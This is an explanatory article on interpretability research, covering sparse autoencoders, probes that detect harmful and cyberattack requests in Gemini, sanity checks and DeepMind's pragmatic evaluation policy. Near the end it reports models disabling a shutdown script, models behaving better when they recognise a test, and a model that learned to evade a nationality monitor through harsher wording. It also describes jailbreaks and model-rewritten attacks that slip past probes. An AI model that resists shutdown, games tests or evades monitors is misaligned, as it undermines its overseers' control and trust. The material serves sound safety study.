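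Much of his case concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had a neuron for all cars, where a larger one had separate neurons for kinds of car. He now interprets a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V-shaped outlines.

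He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning broadens step by step during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might think the model had combined unrelated things.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range counted separately, have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

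The two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them is not a like-for-like increase, as the newsletter thezvi points out. Cammarata warns that the number depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one thing. His method also encourages generous interpretations, because a person who looks long enough at a neuron's examples will often find a theme connecting them. A stricter test would check whether the theme predicts the neuron's response to new inputs. The team already scores Gemma Scope 2's latents in roughly this way, so researchers could run the same test on the same models' neurons.

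Even if most neurons each represent a single feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and each adds its own direction to a residual stream of 12,288 numbers, so those directions have to overlap even if every neuron is easy to interpret. Gemma Scope's autoencoders work on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, rather than on neuron activations. Cammarata would answer that researchers can read the neurons directly instead of decoding the stream. In their 2024 paper on Gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also made a weaker claim than the one he attacks. They noted in a footnote that a sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

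Nanda replied publicly that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He said that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

Part of this disagreement is about how to count concepts. Two researchers could agree on every input that activates the "do it yourself" neuron, yet one could count a single concept with offshoots and the other several concepts. The choice matters in practice. If a monitor relies on a neuron labelled "deception" that also activates on fiction about liars, its operator will get false alarms whether or not the two meanings share a history.

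## Detecting harmful requests: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The mechanistic team used a monitoring task to test whether its autoencoders were useful. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the autoencoders' latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked a task that people with no interest in interpretability also care about, and compared autoencoders with a well-made baseline. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make something smaller possible. The team published the results in March 2025 as a collection of informal notes.

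### Why a few latents might beat a dense probe

The task was to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations. The usual tool is a dense linear probe, which gives a weight to every activation in a layer. With thousands of weights, it can also learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. If only the harmless prompts contained questions, for example, a probe could score well by detecting question marks and then fail on prompts from another source.

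Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and the phrasing people use to trick a model. They expected a good autoencoder to give each concept its own latent, or a small cluster of latents. A probe restricted to a few latents would then be less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. The dense probe would probably do better on familiar data, since it learns directly from the labels, but the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar data.

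### The design

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions. The out-of-distribution test used a different set of harmful requests, harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and internal company chat data.

The team then made both kinds of prompt harder to recognise. It added jailbreaks, which are disguises meant to get a model to comply, to harmful requests, and placed harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. It labelled prompts by what the user wanted, so a harmful request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. Four jailbreaks and two harmless tasks appeared in training, and two more of each appeared only in the out-of-distribution test. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones.

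This produced 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-following version, and probes worked most reliably on its layer 20 activations. A probe scores each token, so the team needed a way to get one score per prompt. Taking the highest score in the prompt worked best, though the score at the marker that ends the user's turn was nearly as good. The team suspects that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker.

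The measure was AUROC, the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful one scores higher. If three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The results

| Probe | On familiar data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
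| Dense, on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One latent | Poor, even on the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best latent after fine-tuning sometimes came close |
| About 20 latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense, on Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.0018 worse than on the activations | 0.048 worse |
| Dense, on the reconstruction after fine-tuning | 0.0024 worse | 0.039 worse |

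Smith and colleagues chose the latents for their sparse probes in two ways. They either ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, or used a regression that sets most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, but the remaining gap was larger on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected the sparse probes to do best.

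The team worried that the comparison was unfair to the autoencoders. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the instruction-following model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies, so they might lack latents specific to chat. The team trained new autoencoders on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no further detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the autoencoders had seen too few such prompts, but Smith and colleagues warn that their set-up may be too noisy to detect small effects.

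The dense probe on reconstructed activations has as many weights as the probe on the original activations, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain why it does worse. The only difference is that its input is the autoencoder's output, which omits whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. For example, suppose harmful prompts have activations (5, 0.3) and harmless ones (5, −0.3). If the autoencoder rebuilds both as (5, 0), it loses the only difference between them. The squared error for each prompt is only 0.09, so a penalty of 2 for another active latent outweighs the benefit of removing that error.

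If the table's differences are in AUROC, the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20 out of distribution, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. On familiar prompts it did only slightly worse than the original probe, so the reconstructions kept enough information to separate the training sets, but the probe was less reliable on requests disguised in new ways. Smith and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders discard relevant information. The information may also have survived, but the training prompts led the probe to rely on other differences. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

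### Finding flaws in the data

The autoencoders helped the team prepare the experiment. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the prompts and found that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The datasets also differed in formatting; for example, some prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main comparison.

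The cleaning also helped the dense probe, which without it would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison therefore understates what the autoencoders contributed. But they may not have been necessary. A parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues think this would have worked for them too. They also point out that the autoencoder need not be trained on the model being monitored, because the flaws are in the data.

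### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise is peculiar to the training examples, and enough data removes it. A spurious correlation, such as the question marks, holds throughout the original collection but not elsewhere. True signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples similar to the training data, so noise cannot explain the difference between them, and the sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations.

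The team offers several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would have too little information even with a perfect autoencoder. It may also depend on the labellers' judgement, though it would then be odd that the dense probe generalised so well. Alternatively, the concept may be simple, but the autoencoder may learn it badly or lack some of the directions needed to represent it. Finally, an autoencoder may represent a spurious correlation as cleanly as a real concept, so restricting a probe to a few latents would not favour the real one.

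Better training might repair missing or badly learned directions, but it would not help if useful concepts are not simple combinations of latents. If spurious latents were to blame, a person could delete them by hand, though the team had already done much the same by cleaning the data. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contribute. The results on reconstructed activations suggest that missing directions are at least part of the explanation.

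### The objection that this was not a test of autoencoders

Sam Marks, who had worked on autoencoders himself, copied the public discussion of the notes to the forum. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations completely into understandable latents, a sparse probe on those latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which he did not consider a claim about autoencoders. He found the negative result valuable but saw little reason to have expected a positive one.

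Nanda replied that people had hoped autoencoders would find concepts nobody had anticipated, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. The experiment tested the last two hopes, and he thought a complete and crisp breakdown "should have worked better". Because detecting harmful intent matters in practice, he counted losing to a linear probe against autoencoders, whatever the cause. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly below the dense probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He said the team disagreed about how much this experiment should change their minds.

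Marks is right that the sparse probes' failure does not establish what is wrong with the autoencoders. His argument applies less well to the dense probe on reconstructed activations, which does not rely on a small set of concepts and allows a direct comparison of the autoencoder's output with its input. That result is narrower than the main comparison, but it does concern the autoencoders themselves.

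He also objected that a probe used only as a classifier, whose direction nobody inspects, is not in his view an interpretability method. When such a probe wins, he thinks this shows that the task needs interpretability less than people had supposed. Conmy, a co-author, agreed with most of this. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, and still thought autoencoders had achieved little for the effort the field had put into them.

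Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads what the latents stand for and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents that tracked gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text had since proved effective too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. But he expected cases where no such shortcut exists. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its user believes give the same answers whenever the user is right, so it may be hard to collect examples that separate them. Another participant doubted that this would often be a problem in practice, given enough effort to create the data.

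A reader raised the related complaint that the test uses a human definition of harm, while the model may use a slightly different one. An autoencoder that had found the model's own concept would look worse than a probe fitted to the human labels. The reader suggested using the probes to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. This would be a better test of whether latents capture the model's own concepts, though a company that wants to block dangerous requests needs the human definition.

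### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", by which it meant work on understanding and improving the autoencoders themselves. It kept them as one tool among others, especially for exploring strange behaviour in a model. It would consider returning to the fundamental research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others solved some of the main problems.

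Smith and colleagues write that the probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough on their own. Other groups had found that autoencoders did not beat simpler methods at probing, at making a model forget information, or at steering. Most successes that included a proper comparison were in narrow cases, such as recognising a regular expression, a search pattern used in programming. But Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse related to biology when they trained the classifier on each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from this on their task, possibly because the relevant information was already concentrated at the end of the prompt.

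The researchers had the same doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in this whole family of methods. They advised anyone still working on them to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at practical tasks and how to train them with less compute.

The team itself took up three other subjects. Model diffing compares two versions of a model, for example before and after further training, to find what changed inside. Model organisms of deception are models trained to deceive, so that researchers know what their tools should find. The team also wanted to interpret thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

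Some work on autoencoders continued. The March notes introduced a penalty on overactive latents, which the team had not tested on practical tasks and offered as an idea for others to build on. Gemma Scope 2 later used a penalty of this kind.

### Probes for Gemini

Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well the dense probe worked, and expected that companies could already use such probes for monitoring that takes little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of monitoring on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the seven authors, including Conmy, who proposed the project, had also written the March notes.

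The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions, and many harmless coding requests resemble both. Another language model could read every prompt, but this can double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds very little cost because it reads activations the first model has already computed.

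The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, using activations from halfway through the model. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another language model had rewritten to avoid detection. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team instructed to classify the prompts. Figures are percentages, and lower is better.

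| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | | | |
| Everyday coding requests | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Short questions about security | 14.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Very long coding requests | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Conversations about security | 19.7 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
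| Short requests | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 6.1 | 3.0 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 13.5 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 63.3 |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | 20.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| *Reported overall error* | 2.04 | 2.64 | 3.53 | 6.18 |

The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as much as a missed attack. Applying those weights to the separate rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. Both figures are higher than the reported totals, so the separate rates are a safer guide.

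The heavy weight on everyday requests makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them if they were short and undisguised, but it would also flag 0.7% of the harmless requests, or about 7,000. Only about one in 78 flagged requests would be an attack. An AUROC close to 1, like the dense probe's in the March experiment, does not rule out this problem because AUROC does not depend on how rare the harmful prompts are.

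### Why long prompts defeat a simple probe

The linear probe in the table averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses the same request.

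Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes false alarms in long prompts. If harmless text produces one misleadingly high score in every 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost certainly contains one. One probe that used the highest single-token score missed no attacks in long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

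The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, then takes a weighted average of the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens. The highest window average becomes the prompt's score. A short harmful passage can therefore trigger the probe however much text surrounds it, while a single odd token usually cannot. The team chose this design partly because its results were more reliable, as other designs had slightly lower errors but much wider margins of uncertainty.

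The attention probe also weights tokens by what they contain, but over the whole prompt at once. When trained on long prompts as well as short ones, it missed only 1.3% of the attacks in the long ones. That training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the long prompts' activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe gave similar results when trained only on short prompts.

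A plain linear probe held up almost perfectly against unfamiliar jailbreaks in the March experiment, but one in the Gemini study missed 70.5% of known jailbreaks and nearly every attack in a long prompt. The studies used different models, kinds of harm and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable. The training method may also have handicapped the later probe. On 12 other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for larger probes. Poor training would not explain the dilution in long prompts, however. Success on one kind of unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence of success on another, even for the method that did best in March.

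The selected probe missed twice as many malicious conversations as Flash did, perhaps because the training data included only 41 of them. It also missed twice as many rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues counted a rewritten attack as successful only if the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, so the rewriting had not simply made the requests harmless. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

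They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for better probes. After about 2,500 designs, it had found one with roughly half the attention probe's error. Its best design performed about as well as the selected probe. The team also used the system to improve the attacks. The scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so the system sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers, and the team had to change the scoring.

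### Cost, and combining a probe with a language model

The selected probe costs more than 10,000 times less to run than a language model. A cascade uses the probe's score when it is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to the language model otherwise. With the best cut-offs, the selected probe and Flash together had a lower error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

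That saving is hard to reconcile with the share of prompts sent to Flash, which Kramár and colleagues give as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as running it on every prompt, and sending 3% about one-thirtieth. The lower figure would make sense if the uncertain prompts were shorter than average. The margins of uncertainty are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the probe, Flash and the cascade is less certain than the cost advantage.

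A cascade also misses any disguised attack that the probe scores very low, because Flash never reads it, even if Flash would have recognised it. The two methods have different weaknesses, but combining them can correct only the mistakes the probe is unsure about.

### Whether the probes are in use

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. They say that the probes guard against cyberattacks and that a separate Google group, Gemini Introspection, added them to the product. They do not state which design or cut-offs Google uses, or how the probes perform on real traffic. The published tests cover only users' prompts, so they do not show how well a probe would detect harm in Gemini's own answers.

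The company's safety documents are less specific. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the probe paper, states that Gemini 3 Pro was capable enough at cyberattacks to trigger an early warning but had not reached the level the company treats as critical. Google DeepMind kept its protections in place as a precaution. It listed filters on users' queries, input processing and fine-tuning among the measures it may use, without mentioning probes.

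## How each group decides that a method works

Kramár and colleagues could count missed attacks and false alarms because their test prompts were labeled. Most interpretability research has no labels that would show, for example, whether a direction is a model's concept of danger, so each group has had to choose some other sign that a method works.

The concept group judges a method by whether it helps people do something better than before. This follows from Kim's aim of using explanations to teach people. Researchers can set a task and see whether people improve, as Schut and her colleagues did with the grandmasters. An explanation that looks convincing but leaves its readers no better at the task has failed. Tests on people are slow, though, and small ones are hard to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues used a test without people, putting the model's description of a new word back into the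 prompt, which measures the effect on the model rather than on a reader. Kim and her co-authors have also used a quicker kind of test that can rule out a method before anyone tries to learn from it.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo, Kim and their colleagues described this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Training stores what a network learns in its parameters, so an explanation of what it has learned ought to change if someone replaces those parameters with random numbers. Their illustration is a function of two inputs:

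*f(x)* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient of this function is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation that reports the gradient changes whenever the weights do.

Suppose a linear model has weights 3 and 1 and its input is (2, 5). The gradient is (3, 1). With random weights of −2 and 4, the gradient is (−2, 4). The output changed with the weights, so the method passes. A method that scored each input by its size would give (2, 5) both times and fail. On a photograph, it would trace bright areas and sharp edges. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird might conclude that the network had relied on the bird, but the photograph alone would produce the same outline with any network.

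The researchers randomised all the weights at once, randomised them in a cascade through the layers, or randomised a single layer and left the others alone. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes a companion test in which a second network learns from the same images with shuffled labels. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should differ between the two networks. According to the review, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended on neither the parameters nor the training data, although both had done well on other measures.

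A pass proves little, because a method that reported the two weights in the wrong order, (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), would respond to every change in the network and still mislead its user. A failure is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. The researchers built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these tasks, the maps from Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps, so the method passed. The researchers also pointed out that nobody knows what the "correct" map is.

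### The same control for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, the mechanistic team's main tool. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on copies with randomised parameters, and on the models as they stood before any training. As a control, they also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

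They scored the autoencoders with a common automated procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. On the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar. An autoencoder can therefore score well even on a model that has learned nothing.

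This is probably because the text already has a structure that a random network does not destroy. A latent active only on a rare word such as "serendipitous" is easy to explain correctly, but the explanation describes the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a latent active on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained models did contain something extra, but the usual scores did not detect it.

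The problem is worst in larger models, since the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. The team at Bristol mostly used the TopK design and did not test Gemma Scope. But the interpretability test in Gemma Scope 2 works in much the same way, so its scores are open to the same doubt until someone runs the randomised control. That doubt does not apply to delta loss, which the mechanistic team treated as its primary measure in 2024. Delta loss depends on how well the model predicts text, and a random model predicts badly with or without the autoencoder. However, delta loss does not measure whether anyone understands the latents.

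The concept group used a network with random parameters as a control for its chess probes, and TCAV compares each concept vector with random vectors.

### AxBench

Another way to judge autoencoders is to test how well they perform specific tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly at Stanford, compared them with simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested how well each method detects whether a text contains a concept and how well it steers the model to include that concept in its answers. Hewitt and colleagues later drew five of their test concepts from this benchmark.

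Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope's autoencoder latents, sampling 500 for each of two layers in each model. An automated pipeline had written the descriptions, which are listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. For every concept, GPT-4o mini wrote answers that contained it, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as negative examples. Training used 144 examples per concept. The detection test added harder negatives that use a related word in another sense, such as an answer about a savings bank when the concept is a river bank.

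To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model answer general instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on the three-part measure that Hewitt and colleagues later used for their new words. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and tested the best strength on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
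|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

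Prompting steered best, and its lead grew on the larger model. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that separates two sets of texts may have little effect when added to the activations. The detection scores warrant caution because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. GPT-4o mini probably uses the same few words whenever it writes about a concept, so a method can do well by recognising only those words. The differences among the top methods matter much less than the gap between them and the autoencoders.

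Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gap comes from the automated descriptions, which lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. When they ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Nanda had advised them on how to choose latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal. With their supervised procedure for selecting and labelling latents, the autoencoders came close to LoRA on the benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison. Using supervision also weakens one of the autoencoder's main advantages, which is that it finds directions without labelled examples.

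### The rules of December 2025

By the end of 2025 the mechanistic team had made this kind of comparison a general policy, which it published in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In 2024 the team had compared autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, which it now considers one of several "significant tactical errors". A lower error was better, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called these metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

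The team learned more once it made predictions that could fail. It predicted that a probe limited to a few latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the March 2025 experiment on harmful requests found the opposite. The team still saw a use for autoencoders, which had revealed things nobody was looking for, such as latents that are active on names the model knows facts about. Steering with those latents could make a model invent answers about unknown people or decline easy questions about famous ones. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, the team now recommends building a labelled dataset. It mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed to make better detectors of personal information, though not on English text alone.

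Under the new policy, the team starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task that stands in for it on today's models. For example, one goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested. Those models do not exist yet, so the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on its tests, apparently because the model recognised them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

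A good score on a proxy can be misleading. The direction for recognising a test might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the 8% rate of misbehaviour rather than reveal it. The team does not believe this happened, but considers it important to check. It also gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises open admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a poor benchmark but miss a competent liar. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal.

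The team also expects researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to use complicated ones only when those fail. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, after which a project needs an objective task that confirms its insight. Researchers may extend the period, but preferably only once.

The confirmation should not depend on terms specific to interpretability. If a latent affects the model and its examples suggest that it represents awareness of tests, the team counts that as weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if steering with a vector made from prompts about tests makes the model blackmail more often, because someone who has never heard of latents can check that. The baselines matter most when a project claims to offer a better method. A project that claims to explain something can instead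 test its explanation by using it to make a prediction that might turn out false.

This leaves room for tasks that resemble the concept group's. The team praises one in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. People have to learn something about the model to succeed. Unlike with the grandmasters' puzzles, the organisers know the answer for certain because they put it there. The team also notes as a weakness that the searchers' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so an elaborate text search could solve much of the problem.

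### Models that disabled their own shutdown

The team illustrates its preference for simple methods with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through math problems on a computer, requesting them one at a time. A message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer before the model had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

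This might have been a sign of self-preservation. The team wanted to know whether the behaviour was misaligned or had a harmless explanation. They started by reading the model's reasoning because methods that use the internals took a lot of compute on a model of that size. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the mathematics first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

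Written reasoning can be misleading, but here it only supplied a hypothesis, which the second step tested by changing the prompt. The result shows that the behaviour depended on unclear priorities. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, since a model that preferred to finish its work unless firmly forbidden might behave the same way. The explanation also does not cover every model, because Palisade, an AI safety organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not examine those models and could only guess that training on coding had taught them to treat the script as a puzzle.

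### Flattery judged by both standards

A hypothetical example about a single concept, with invented numbers, illustrates the difference between the groups. A researcher finds a latent in a chatbot that seems to stand for flattery, and a language model writes a description of it.

By the concept group's standard, she should first repeat the work on a randomised copy of the chatbot. If the latents there look just as convincing, hers may only track words like "brilliant". She should then recruit two groups of readers. Both groups see examples of the chatbot's answers, but only one sees the description. Each reader predicts whether the chatbot will flatter the sender of each of 20 new messages.

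By the mechanistic team's standard, she needs a goal and a proxy task. Her goal is a chatbot that tells people about their mistakes. For the proxy task, she collects essays with serious errors and counts how often the chatbot praises an essay without mentioning the errors. She then compares suppressing the latent with simpler remedies, starting with a sentence in the prompt that asks for honest criticism.

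| | Readers' correct predictions out of 20 | Essays praised without mention of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention or description | 11 | 40% |
| A sentence in the prompt | not applicable | 12% |
| The latent and its description | 15 | 22% |
| A steering direction that nobody can describe | 11 | 5% |

The latent passes the concept group's test because readers who saw its description understood the chatbot better. It fails the mechanistic team's test because one sentence in the prompt works better and takes almost no effort. The direction that nobody can describe fails the concept group's test and passes the mechanistic team's. The researcher should use that direction if she wants to sell an honest chatbot, but it won't help her teach people how the chatbot behaves.

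Flattery is also an easy case, because people can recognise it in the answers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) therefore exclude it from the kind of deception they want to detect. Developers can measure how much a chatbot flatters its users and train it to stop. However, a model that deceived people strategically might behave well whenever it noticed a test, so its behaviour would not reliably show whether it was deceptive.

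### Concepts without an answer key

The concept group has trouble checking its results when it looks for knowledge that people lack. In the chess study, a grandmaster's answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable because chess has winners and AlphaZero is very strong, but it only tests whether the player found the move, not whether they learned the concept. No human expert could state the concept independently and confirm that the player had learned it. Checking is harder with a language model because a conversation has no winner. It is harder still when the method is itself a person's conversation with the model, as in the 2025 paper by Kim, Nanda and others.

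People already understand the concept of deception, so the mechanistic team has a different problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Whether an answer qualifies depends on what the model believes and intends, which nobody can observe directly. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues give three reasons for thinking they don't have enough.

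A model may mislead by reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without any plan to do so, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so without intending to deceive her. In a harder case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which evaded the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the model adapts to what its audience believes.

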